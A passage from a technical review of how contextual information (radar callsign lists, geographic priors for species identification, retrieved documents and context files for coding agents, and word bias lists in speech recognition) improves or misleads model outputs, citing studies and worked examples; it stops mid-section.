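Step 2 is a form of shallow fusion. It makes a callsign less likely to be dropped during the search, but it roughly doubles the memory needed for the language model, because the software keeps both the original and the modified copy. Step 3 doesn't change the language model, but it can only promote callsigns already in the lattice. *Boosting of Contextual Information in ASR for Air-Traffic Call-Sign Recognition* (Kocour, Veselý and colleagues, 2021) used a similar pair of steps, applying discounts to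 single words first and then to whole callsigns.

The table gives the percentage of callsigns that the recogniser of Nigmatulina and colleagues transcribed without a single wrong word, using both steps.

| Recordings | Callsigns listed (median) | No list | Radar list | Only the correct callsign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy public radio | 29 | 41.3% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Vienna controllers | 19 | 84.6% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
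| Prague controllers | 5 | 94.2% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

The radar list gave 85% to 91% of the improvement that came from boosting only the correct callsign, so the other aircraft on the list did little harm. In one case, using the list corrected the recogniser's output from "ryanair four bye bye" to "ryanair four tango mike". But a quarter of the callsigns on noisy radio were still wrong even when only the correct one was boosted, so a better list could not have fixed those errors.

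The overall word error rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% on noisy radio. It stayed at 3.1% on the Prague recordings, although more than half of the callsign errors disappeared.

### Identifying the aircraft

A controller's display needs the aircraft's code, which even a perfect transcript may not determine. Speakers often shorten callsigns, saying "three nine two papa" for "austrian three nine two papa". The list can then supply the missing airline.

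Nigmatulina, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Step Approach to Leverage Contextual Data*, added a step after transcription. A language model marks the callsign in the transcript. The software then counts the changes needed to turn the marked words into each callsign on the radar list, weighting some changes more than others, and chooses the closest. The table shows how often the system produced the correct code.

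| Recordings | No list | Boosting in the lattice | Closest match | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy public radio | 42.8% | 53.1% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Prague | 64.4% | 66.9% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Vienna | 48.4% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| London | 35.2% | 37.1% | 87.0% | 88.9% |

Choosing the closest match produced nearly all of the improvement. Much of this came from interpreting the words better rather than transcribing them more accurately. Even with human transcripts of the London recordings, the system found the correct code only 67.4% of the time without the list, compared with 94.0% with it.

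In *Call-sign Recognition and Understanding for Noisy Air-Traffic Transcripts Using Surveillance Information* (2022), Blatt, Kocour and colleagues trained a model to take a transcript and a list of callsigns as input and output the callsign in its coded form. If a recogniser drops "five" from "ryanair eight five three kilo", the remaining words form a valid callsign, RYR83K, that belongs to a different flight. A model that is also given a list containing RYR853K can recover the missing digit. On the noisiest transcripts, the list raised accuracy from 16.4% to 57.0%, although only 27% of those transcripts contained the correct callsign.

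Longer lists were harder to use, especially with poor transcripts. Going from 1 to 19 listed callsigns lowered accuracy by 12% on the noisiest transcripts and by 5% on better ones. Listing several flights from the same airline caused no trouble. When two listed airlines used the same flight number, as in DLH83K and CSA83K, accuracy fell by about 10% on the noisiest transcripts, but this overlap occurred in only 2.7% of cases.

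*The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, by Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, counts a command as recognised only if the callsign, the type of instruction and its value are all correct, so a wrong callsign makes the whole command count as wrong. HAAWAII is a European project that tested its software on speech from Frankfurt, Vienna, London and Iceland. Supplying the callsigns of nearby aircraft improved command recognition by more than 20 percentage points. Knowing whether a pilot or a controller was speaking added up to 16 points.

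*Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Shetty, Helmke and colleagues, also proposes using the aircraft's code to highlight the aircraft on the controller's display as soon as its pilot calls, so that the controller doesn't have to search for it.

### Naming an aircraft without hearing the callsign

Context can be enough to give an answer without any speech. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (Blatt and Klakow, 2024) added each aircraft's position to the list. Controllers tend to give certain instructions in certain parts of the sky, so the model learned a three-dimensional map for each of six instruction types, such as turns and altitude changes. It identifies the instruction type from the transcript, scores every aircraft on that type's map, and combines these scores with how well each callsign matches the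 words.

This helps when the start of a transmission is missing, because the callsign is often lost but the instruction remains. Blatt and Klakow also tested the model with no transcript. It averaged the maps for all instruction types and identified the right aircraft 37% of the time, in an airspace with about 30 aircraft. The test set had only about 100 transcripts, but random guessing would have been right about 3% of the time.

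A callsign guessed from position alone could be useful for recordings too noisy to transcribe, which made up about a tenth of one large collection. But the guess would name the wrong aircraft nearly two thirds of the time, and a controller who saw only the callsign could not tell that it was a guess. The display should therefore distinguish guessed callsigns from those that someone said.

### Callsigns in prompts and newer models

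Putting callsigns in a prompt has worked less well. In *Improving ASR and Callsign Detection in Air Traffic Control Speech*, Piaget (2025) prompted several versions of Whisper with 15 callsigns, up to 15 example transcripts, or the sentence "Air traffic control communication". The best realistic combination of model and prompt got 42.4% of callsigns completely right. Even a prompt with the exact callsign brought only a limited improvement. However, Piaget drew the 15 callsigns at random from the test set instead of using the aircraft nearby at the time, so the experiment doesn't show what a live list in the prompt would achieve.

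The example transcripts improved overall accuracy most. Fifteen of them cut the word error rate of a Whisper model already fine-tuned on air traffic speech from 17.8%, with no prompt, to 15.9%. The versions without fine-tuning improved much more, and a single example helped them more than the general description did. This fits the idea that Cochran's air traffic prompts gave Whisper a style to copy, but Piaget converted digits to words before scoring, so number formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the examples came from the test recordings, the gains may be larger than a user would get.

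Training on air traffic speech teaches a model the standard phrases, but new flights bring new callsigns. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) assembles 203 hours of this speech with callsign data from aircraft broadcasts. Of the 366 callsigns in its evaluation recordings, 133 never occur in the training set. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) reports a word error rate of 16.70% for a speech LLM trained with added metadata. It also proposes extracting the callsign, command and value from each transmission to check whether the pilot repeated an instruction correctly.

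### When the right aircraft isn't on the list

Helmke and colleagues measured how often controllers gave a command to an aircraft whose callsign was missing from the list. This happened for 0.02% of callsigns in the Vienna data, 2.3% in Frankfurt, 4.1% in London and 5.5% in Iceland. They had no flight plans for Iceland, and the surveillance data missed every flight with the code FEI, which controllers pronounce "arctic eagle". Li and colleagues had to add callsigns by hand because the broadcast data didn't include every callsign spoken in their evaluation recordings.

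A system that gives listed callsigns a bonus can still choose a correct callsign that is missing from the list, but only if the audio supports it strongly enough to outscore similar callsigns that receive the bonus. The two-step method is riskier because it takes the callsign found in the transcript and chooses the closest entry on the list, and the paper describes no limit on how different the two may be. If RYR853K is missing and RYR83K is listed, the system may assign the instruction to the wrong flight.

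Helmke and colleagues conclude that missing callsigns are "tolerable", but none of their eight hypotheses tests this directly. A simple calculation supports their conclusion for average accuracy. Even if every missing callsign caused an error, callsign accuracy in Iceland would fall by at most 5.5 points, which is small compared with most of the gains above.

The average doesn't show that a list also changes the kind of error. Without a list, a misheard callsign often matches no aircraft in the area, and Nigmatulina and colleagues point out that such a mismatch shows the recognised command is invalid. A system that always chooses from the list removes this warning, because every wrong callsign belongs to a real aircraft. The closest available measurement is Huber and Waibel's test on earnings calls, where lists without any of the right words made one method insert words that nobody had said.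 Callsigns resemble each other more than company names do, so the effect could be larger in air traffic control.

*Automatic Speech Recognition and its Contextual Enhancement for Singapore ATC Voice Communication* (Madhathil, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy. The software searches the recogniser's best candidate transcripts for one that contains a listed callsign. If it finds none, it keeps the recogniser's first choice, so an unlisted callsign can still appear in the output. This protection fails if a lower-ranked candidate contains a different callsign that is on the list. The team took its lists from the test transcripts, so its results don't show how often that would happen.

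### Location as a prior for identifying species

Some species look almost the same but live in different places, such as the European toad and the spiny toad. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, combine a photograph I with its location and date x:

P(y|I,x) ∝ P(y|I) · P(y|x)

Here P(y|I) is the image classifier's probability for species y, and P(y|x) is the situational prior. The formula assumes that the photograph and the location give no further information about each other once we know the species, and that all species are equally common overall. Without the second assumption, we have to divide by P(y), which turns the formula into the reweighting rule for label shift.

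A whitelist is a simpler and stricter alternative. In *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Chu, Potetz and colleagues (2019) set the prior to 1 if the training data contained the species within a certain distance of the photograph, and to 0 otherwise. They compared this with a prior based on counting nearby records of each species, using photographs of 5,089 species from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. A radius of 100 miles worked best for both methods.

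| Method | Correct species |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 70.1% |
| Prior from counts within 100 miles | 69.4% |
| Whitelist within 100 miles | 72.6% |
| Learned location model | 79.0% |

The counted prior made the classifier slightly worse. As Chu and colleagues describe it, this prior gives zero probability to species without nearby records, so it excludes the same species as the whitelist, but it also favours species with many records over those with few. They think this hurt performance because the test photographs were spread more evenly across species than the training records. The prior's frequencies were therefore wrong for the test, while the whitelist ignores frequencies.

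Applying a prior can also count the same evidence twice. If a photograph's background shows a desert, the classifier may already favour desert species, and the location then favours them again. Chu and colleagues avoided this by freezing the image classifier and training a small network that turns latitude and longitude into a correction to each species' score. The network learns from the errors the classifier still makes, so it relies on location only as much as that improves the result.

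Soft priors can work well when they are learned carefully. Mac Aodha and colleagues trained a network to predict where and when each species occurs, and multiplied its output by the classifier's. On a dataset of 8,142 species, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7%. A better classifier, which used larger images, still improved from 66.2% to 77.5%. On everyday categories such as "band" and "ipod", accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 50.7%, because these occur almost everywhere.

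Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) worked with iNaturalist staff to scale this up in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*. They trained range models on 35.5 million sightings of 47,375 species, then tested them as priors for identifying species in 282,974 photographs. The best model raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and a model trained on at most ten sightings per species still raised it by 4.3. Simple logistic regression models described the ranges badly and lowered accuracy by up to 5.6 points.

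An accurate map isn't always the most useful prior. Across 12 of the models, agreement with one set of expert range maps correlated at only 0.39 with the improvement in identifying photographs. An operator should therefore test a prior on the task it will be used for.

### An animal outside its range

A whitelist prevents a model from identifying an animal that nobody has recorded nearby, however clear the photograph. A soft prior allows the identification if the photograph is convincing enough, and the smallest probability in the prior determines how convincing it must be.

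Suppose a bird has strayed far from home. In this invented example, the classifier gives the correct species 0.98 and a similar local species 0.02, and the prior for the local species is 0.3. If the prior for the correct species is 0.001, its combined probability is only 14%, and the model picks the local species. If that prior is 0.01, the combined probability rises to 62%, and the model picks the correct species.

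Mac Aodha and colleagues trained their prior to treat a species as absent wherever nobody had recorded it. They call this "a very strong assumption", but it lets the prior firmly reject the classifier's mistakes. They compared the prior with simpler methods that look up the nearest records, and in those methods they added a small, equal probability for every species. This improved accuracy because some test photographs came from places with no training records nearby. It also keeps those methods from ruling out an animal that has strayed outside its usual range.

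Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on these cases. Most photographs show animals where people expect them, so a prior can improve the average even if the model misses nearly every animal in an unexpected place. Those sightings may be the most valuable, for example when an invasive species first arrives. If the model suggests a similar local species and the user accepts it, the new arrival goes unrecorded, and a range map based on those records will still show the species as absent.

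An application could reduce this risk by showing the result from the photograph alone whenever location changes the answer. Zoos need different treatment because their animals may live thousands of miles from their natural range. Chu and colleagues suggest a whitelist of species previously observed at each zoo.

### Keeping the facts current and allowing the model to overrule them

The facts must be fresher when the possible answers change quickly. Species ranges change slowly, and Mac Aodha and colleagues found that the date added little once the model had the location. On the dataset with 8,142 species, adding the date raised accuracy from 72.4% to 72.7%. The largest gain was 0.9 percentage points, on bird photographs that the team had paired with locations and dates from separate sightings.

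Time matters far more in air traffic control. Nigmatulina and colleagues also tried adding every callsign that radar had registered at any time in their data to the language model, between 17,000 and 280,000 callsigns depending on the test set. This changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.6 points. Boosting only the current callsigns in the lattice, at most 50 per utterance, raised accuracy by 1.9 to 11.2 points. The two methods act at different stages, so the age and length of the callsign list may not explain the whole difference.

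Some methods are too slow to use fresh facts. Madhathil and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes to rebuild a language model around a new list of aircraft, and by then the traffic had changed. Their faster method searches the candidate transcripts using a list that covers one hour. Because the list covers a longer period, they don't have to match the radar data to each utterance exactly, but it also includes aircraft that have already left.

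Context can mislead even when it is only five seconds old. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller said "lufthansa four four six" and the recogniser wrote "four five six", which was equally close to two aircraft on the list, DLH446 and DLH457. The software wrongly chose DLH457 because the previous transmission had been to that aircraft. Using the previous transmission helped with pilots, who often shorten their replies, but it increased errors when the data contained only controllers, who move from one aircraft to the next.

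The model also needs a way to reject what the context suggests. Schmidt, Oualil and colleagues (2014), in *Context Based Recognition Network Adaptation for Improving On Line ASR*, continually rebuilt the recogniser's grammar to fit the current traffic, which reduced the number of possible transcripts. If such a grammar leaves out an aircraft, the recogniser can't transcribe a reference to it, however clear the speech, whereas a bonus or a soft prior favours the expected aircraft without ruling out others.

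Sometimes it is safest for speech recognition software to output no callsign. The HAAWAII software gives each result a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the operator can discard results below a threshold. Controllers mostly cared more about avoiding errors than about catching every command, so Helmke and colleagues used a score that gives errors extra weight. By that score, the best threshold for callsigns was usually between 0.7 and 0.8. When the software discards a result, the controller can enter the command by hand, as controllers do now without speech recognition.

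## Does retrieved text help language models in unfamiliar domains?

Retrieved text helps most when it contains a fact the model lacks. Documentation for recently changed software functions raised the share of working code from 34% to 58% in a test of 11 language models. However, files that describe a software project did not measurably change how often coding agents completed their tasks. Text that doesn't fit the task can make a model perform worse than it would with no text.

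### From documents to a prompt

Searching for text and placing it in a model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual ASR with Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model*, used it at Amazon to correct speech transcripts:

1. The software splits the available documents into passages of 320 characters. Neighbouring passages overlap by 20 characters, so that less is lost where a passage ends in the middle of a phrase.
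2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. The recogniser Whisper makes a first transcript, and the embedding model turns that into a vector too. This is the query.
4. The software compares the query q with each passage d by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It keeps the four passages with the highest values.
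5. A language model receives the four passages, the first transcript and an instruction to correct it. In the most accurate version, it receives the audio as well.

The retrievers that shorten bias lists work in much the same way, except that they search for single phrases and usually start from the audio.

Suppose Whisper mishears "hydralazine" and writes "start hydroxyzine twenty five milligrams for her blood pressure". The words "blood pressure" could lead the search to a passage in the ward's guidelines that recommends hydralazine for high blood pressure, and the language model could then correct the name. But the query also contains "hydroxyzine", which could lead the search to a passage about that drug instead.

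### How much the retrieved text improved the transcripts

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on company earnings calls, using documents about each call, and on European Parliament speeches, using a large collection of parliamentary proceedings. They fine-tuned Qwen-Audio-Chat, a speech LLM, to make the corrections. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| System | Earnings calls, WER | Earnings calls, rare words | Parliament, WER | Parliament, rare words |
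|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 10.92 | 10.95 | 9.59 | 20.94 |
| Corrected without retrieved text | 8.99 | 9.46 | 5.65 | 17.80 |
| Corrected with retrieved text | 8.65 | 8.83 | 5.17 | 12.57 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a second, fine-tuned model. Retrieval accounted for only 15% of the fall in word error rate on the earnings calls and 11% on the speeches. It helped more with rare words, removing 29% of the remaining rare-word errors in the speeches, though only 7% in the earnings calls.

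These gains depended on the fine-tuning. Without it, retrieved passages raised the speech LLM's WER on the earnings calls from 19.11% to 42.48%. During fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues left out the retrieved text a fifth of the time and hid some of the words in the first transcript, so that the model would learn to weigh the audio, the transcript and the passages against each other. They also trained the model on other earnings calls, so the test measures how well retrieval supplies one company's vocabulary within a familiar type of speech.

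### Missing documents, failed searches and unused passages

A retrieved passage can correct a word only if the documents contain the word, the search finds the right passage and the model uses it. Xiao and colleagues measured the first two conditions by counting how many of the rare words spoken in the earnings calls appeared in the documents and in the four retrieved passages. The documents contained 69% of the rare words, so even a perfect search would have missed 31%. The retrieved passages contained 42%, so the search missed about two fifths of the words that the documents could have supplied.

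Mistakes in the first transcript explain few of the rare words that the search missed. With passages of 1,000 characters, searching with Whisper's transcript found 48.2% of the rare words, and searching with the correct transcript found 48.4%. A more likely cause is that the search compares meanings. A sentence about quarterly sales resembles many passages about sales, so the one that names the right product may not rank among the top four.

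Longer passages contain more of the rare words, with diminishing returns. Lengthening passages from 50 to 320 characters raised the share of rare words they contained from 29% to 42%, but going to 1,000 characters added only six percentage points. Most of the extra text is also irrelevant to the sentence being corrected.

The evidence is less clear on how often the model used the words it was given. On the earnings calls, retrieval raised the F-score for rare words from 0.80 to 0.88, a large improvement, but the error rate on rare words fell only slightly.

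Xiao and colleagues also built a version that received a list of words from the same documents. With the list alone, its word error rate (WER) was 8.13%, lower than with retrieved passages. Adding the passages to the list reduced the error rate on rare words from 8.59% to 8.37% but raised the WER to 8.61%, probably because the passages contained irrelevant text. An operator who mainly needs names spelled correctly may therefore do better with a list.

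### Documents from a setting with different rules

A search can work perfectly and still mislead the model if the collection comes from a place where the correct answers are different. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, analysed this for a model that retrieves labelled examples, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and then labels a new one. They prove that

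excess error in the new setting ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × excess error in the collection's setting

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. λ limits how much input frequencies can differ between the two settings. κ is a minimum for how clearly the collection's labels favour the right answer, compared with labels from the new setting. ε is the largest share of new cases in which the labels may fall short of that minimum, for example because the correct answer has changed.

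Under pure covariate shift, where only the inputs differ, ε is zero. The shift multiplies the error by up to λ, but the error still shrinks towards zero as the model retrieves more examples from a large enough collection. Under concept shift, where the correct answers differ, retrieving more examples doesn't reduce ε. For example, if ε = 10%, λ = 2 and κ = 1, cutting the excess error in the collection's setting from 1% to 0.1% lowers the bound only from 12% to 10.2%. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the collection can guarantee an excess error below ε/2.

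The paper's alternative to retrieval is a random sample of examples from the new setting. These have the right labels, but most are unlike the case at hand, so only the few nearest are informative. Examples retrieved from a large collection are all close to the case. In a fairly smooth problem (α = β = 1 in the paper's notation), using eight times as many examples divides the bound on excess error by eight with retrieval and by four with random examples, apart from the fixed ε.

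In a simulation with 16 examples, retrieval worked better than random examples from the right setting until the collection had the wrong rule for about 40% of cases. With more examples, the random ones became better at a much lower percentage.

Zhu and colleagues then tested this on sentences that many people had rated as positive or negative, often disagreeing. They treated each of 878 people as a separate setting and asked Qwen3.5-4B to predict that person's ratings. Retrieving similar sentences from the person's own earlier ratings worked much better than choosing them at random. When the collection also included ratings from 100 other people, retrieval was still better with up to 16 examples. When it included ratings from all 1,481 people, or only from others, retrieval got worse, and random examples from the person's own ratings eventually worked better. The same happened with a larger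 model, Qwen3.5-27B.

The proofs cover only choices between two answers and assume that the model takes a majority vote among the examples, so they only approximate a real language model. But the warning against pooling everything available still matters in practice. If a hospital adds another hospital's notes to its collection, it will retrieve more similar cases, but its model may also start writing "500 milligrams" where its own doctors want "500 mg".

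### Examples from the target domain in forecasting

Examples from the new domain would presumably help more than examples from the training domains. Saha and Shmakov (2026) tested this at Walmart with a model that reads a few example series before it predicts a new one (*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*). They trained a version without climate or healthcare data and tested it on those two domains.

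| Source of the examples | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and healthcare | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| The training domains | 69.0% | 50.8% |
| Climate and healthcare, distorted | 66.2% | 46.7% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that the model won, and the skill score is its average improvement over a forecast that repeats the last season. Examples from the target domain were better by one measure and slightly worse by the other, so the test gives little reason to prefer them. Distorting the examples clearly worsened the forecasts by both measures. Saha and Shmakov chose the examples at random within each domain, and searching for similar series might have helped more.

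Forecasting may also be a poor test of this effect, because a series' history already contains most of the information the model needs. On a set of single-variable forecasts without a deliberate domain shift, four examples raised the skill score only from 37.1% to 37.8%. Examples raised the same model's accuracy from 21% to 81% when it had to classify series using labels whose meaning changed from one test to the next and could be learned only from the examples.

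### Software libraries that changed after training

Software provides a cleaner test of missing facts. Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and new versions of a library add, change or remove functions. A model's training data can't include changes made after it was trained, and running the code it writes shows whether that code is correct.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes in popular Python libraries, made after the training data of the 11 models they tested ended. They asked each model for a short program that used the changed function. One prompt contained only a brief description of the change, for example that SciPy had dropped its histogram function and users should call NumPy's instead. Another added the function's full documentation. A third also included instructions to reason first and then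 check the code.

Ashik and colleagues report separately how many programs tried to use the change and how many of those ran. Combining their counts gives the share of all programs that did both:

| Prompt | All 11 models | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 34% | 57% |
| Description and documentation | 58% | 72% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-checking | 67% | 80% |

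The models failed in 42% of cases, or 33% when they checked their work, even though the prompt always contained the right documentation. None of these failures therefore came from the search. No test omitted the context entirely, so the table understates the total benefit.

These are old and mostly small models, and newer ones probably use documentation better. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to fill in a missing function call in real code written for one of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Adding a description of the right function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of that gain may come from telling the models what the code was meant to do, which the surrounding lines don't always show.

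Adding the version number to the description tended to change the models' answers but did not raise accuracy any further. Speech models responded similarly when Wang and colleagues told them only that a talk was about medicine. A label helps only if the model already knows what follows from it, and these models apparently hadn't learned which functions each version of a library has, which the documentation states directly.

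An agent with access to documentation still has to recognise when to consult it. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model often falls back on a familiar function that still runs in the version in use, so no error prompts the agent to check. In their tests without tools, GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on functions that had stayed the same and 86% on functions that had changed. Extra reasoning raised the scores of three other models but did not close the gap between unchanged and changed functions.

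Tests with a real search are rarer. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, in which retrieving documentation for the right library version improved code completion for eight libraries. Ashik and colleagues cite another experiment in which retrieval improved success by up to 13.5% on Rust functions the model had not seen. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* also says that many such benchmarks compare the model's code with a reference without running it, so they can count a plausible call as correct even if it would crash.

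### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Documentation of a changed function often contradicts what the model learned about the old version in training. The models had more trouble with modified functions than with new ones, which they had not seen in training. With full documentation, 58% of attempts to use a modified function ran, compared with 66% across all three kinds of change. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change, such as a renamed parameter, leaves most of the old pattern intact, and the model then completes the pattern as it learned it.

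Adding the documentation made results worse in some of these cases. GPT-4o mini produced working code for 94 of the 128 modified functions with only the short description, but for 87 with the documentation as well. CodeLlama-13B fell from 44 to 17. The short description covers what has changed, while the documentation also includes many details that haven't, which may be why it sometimes distracted the models.

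With the best prompt, more programs failed while trying to follow the change than ignored it. Of 2,970 programs, 195 ignored the change, and only about a sixth of those used the old function alone. Another 781 tried to follow it but failed to run, most often because of wrong parameters. Asking the models to check their code reduced this kind of error far more than asking them to reason before writing it.

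Evidence on larger models is mixed. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that when a prompt conflicted with what a code-writing model remembered, the model relied more on memory if it was larger and the task was easier. Ashik and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were generally more likely to adopt the documented change. The two findings may be compatible, because a small model can fail to understand the documentation, while a large model has more confident memory that can override it.

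### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents are language models that read and edit a project's files and run commands. More than 60,000 public projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts work. The file usually describes how the project is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow, so it is a kind of deployment context.

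*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on real programming tasks with no context file, with one the agent had generated, and with one the project's developers had written. It used 300 tasks from well-known projects without developer-written files and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects that had them.

| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
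|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Well-known projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | Lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | Lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of these changes in success is distinguishable from chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

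The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents ran it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the higher cost. But agents given an overview of the project did not find the files they needed to change any sooner. An agent can search the project itself, so the overview mostly repeated what was already available.

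*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compares supplying all the context with letting the agent retrieve it. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, three times each under each condition.

| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages that the agent could look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

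With so few tasks, the experiment would probably have missed any modest effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points. His inspection of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent wrote nearly all of a requested optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed an expired login after a failure, but the task required renewing it beforehand. The files contained nothing that would have prevented either mistake.

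The files did help when they contained something that was slow to discover. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in the prompt, it ran the full set 2.4 times, and its attempts took about a quarter less time. Khatri identified this pattern only after looking at the data. It was based on only five tasks and did not appear with Codex.

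Both experiments count a task as successful if the code passes its tests, so a file that makes an agent follow the team's naming conventions would get no credit for doing so, although the team may have written it for that purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the agent couldn't learn from the project itself.

### Irrelevant passages

Irrelevant context can waste money or seriously harm performance. The project overviews mainly made the agents slower and more expensive. The time-series model was much more sensitive because it infers the task from its examples. Its skill score fell from 37.1% without examples to 20.4% with examples from an unrelated task, such as classification when it had to forecast. Examples with the right inputs but shuffled outputs lowered it to 30.9%.

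Retrieval can also return irrelevant passages along with useful ones. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model to correct the parliamentary speeches, retrieved passages lowered its error rate on rare words from 21.5% to 16.8% but raised its overall word error rate from 8.7% to 9.3%. The passages supplied the names but caused errors in the ordinary words around them. The version that also received the audio improved on both measures, perhaps because it could check the passages against the sound.

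### Passages compared with word lists

The effect of a retrieved passage, like that of a word list, depends on its relevance and length. Longer passages involve the same compromise that Kong and colleagues found with longer shortlists. Qwen-Audio-Chat needed training before retrieved passages improved its transcripts, just as Phi-4-Multimodal needed training before it could use long word lists.

A word list only makes some answers more likely, whereas a retrieved passage can provide a rule that can't be inferred from the input, such as a function's new name or a clinic's preferred spelling. Retrieval can therefore correct for concept shift, provided that the passage comes from the setting where the model is running.

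A wrong retrieved passage is harder to detect than a wrong entry in a speech recogniser's bias list, because the input may not contradict it. If a bias list contains hydroxyzine but the doctor clearly says "hydralazine", the audio contradicts the list. If a retrieved guideline gives the wrong dose, nothing in a question about the dose contradicts it, so the model can compare the guideline only with its memory. Attackers exploit this weakness with poisoned documents. Software is an exception, because an agent can run the code to check the documentation.

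## When does context make a model report words that were never said?

A word list makes a model report a false word when an entry sounds similar to what the speaker said and the model's preference for listed words outweighs the difference in sound. The risk grows with longer lists, and a long list that rarely applies can cause more errors than it corrects. Speech LLMs can also make errors that have little to do with similar sounds, such as repeating one name or leaving out most of a recording. Several methods reduce these errors, but they usually require more training or computing, or lose some accuracy.

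### How a listed word replaces the right one

With shallow fusion, a simple comparison decides the outcome. Let m be the right word's lead, meaning the recogniser's log-probability for the correct transcript minus its log-probability for the same transcript with a similar-sounding word instead. If only the similar word is on the list, it receives the bonus λ, and the recogniser chooses it whenever

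λ > m

Suppose a doctor says "hydroxyzine" on a ward whose list contains hydralazine but not hydroxyzine. The recogniser gives hydroxyzine a probability of 0.75 and hydralazine 0.25, so hydroxyzine leads by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. A bonus of 1.5 for listed words exceeds that lead, so the transcript contains the wrong drug, although the recogniser would have been right without the list. If clearer audio had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the lead would have been about 2.2, and the transcript would have been correct even with the bonus.

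When the model is choosing between only two words, the right one needs a probability above e^λ/(1 + e^λ) to be chosen. That is 82% for a bonus λ of 1.5, 95% for 3 and 99.3% for 5.

An operator can prevent a particular mix-up between two drugs by listing both names. If both receive the same total bonus, the gap between their scores doesn't change, so the list no longer helps to tell them apart. It still favours both over other words.

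Large bonuses are workable because recognisers usually give ordinary words a much higher probability than the alternatives. Huang and Wang's best bonus, 5 per token, added 10 to the log probability of a listed word of two tokens, which multiplies its probability by about 22,000. Unlisted words were still recognised almost as well as before, so hardly any of them can have had a listed alternative probable enough for the bonus to put it ahead.

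### How the risk grows with the list

Each additional entry is another chance of a false match. Suppose that, in any one recording, each entry has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sounding close enough to something the speaker said to replace it. If the entries are independent, the chance of at least one false word with N entries is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^N

With 10 entries, false matches would spoil 0.5% of recordings, rising to 5% with 100 entries and 39% with 1,000. In reality, the false matches would probably cluster in the same unclear recordings and so spoil fewer of them.

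The bonus should also be smaller when the list is longer. Under the reweighting rule, the right adjustment for a name depends on how often people say it in the new setting. If the list grows from 10 names to 1,000 but speakers mention listed names just as often in total, each name is on average a hundred times less likely, so the bonus should be lower by log(100), or about 4.6. If an operator tunes the bonus on a short list and then adds the whole staff directory, the bonus will be much too high.

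How fast accuracy falls depends on how similar the entries are. In *Phoneme-Based Contextualization for Cross-Lingual Speech Recognition in End-to-End Models*, Hu, Bruguier and colleagues (2019) tested an English recogniser on synthetic requests for directions to places in France. The word error rate was 35.9% without a list and 9.1% when the list held only the right place. With 1,000 French place names on the list, it was about 27%, so the extra names cancelled about two thirds of the benefit.

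Many of the errors were other names from the list. In a request for directions, Megève became Métropole, and Saint-Honoré became Citroën. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to names that begin with similar sounds, since their method gives a bonus for each sound as it matches. The random words in the LibriSpeech test did much less harm to Le and colleagues' best system. A list of drugs or surnames is likely to resemble the French list more than the random one.

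### When a list does more harm than good

A list can correct a listed word only in recordings that contain one, but it can insert a false word in any recording. Take 1,000 recordings, with invented rates:

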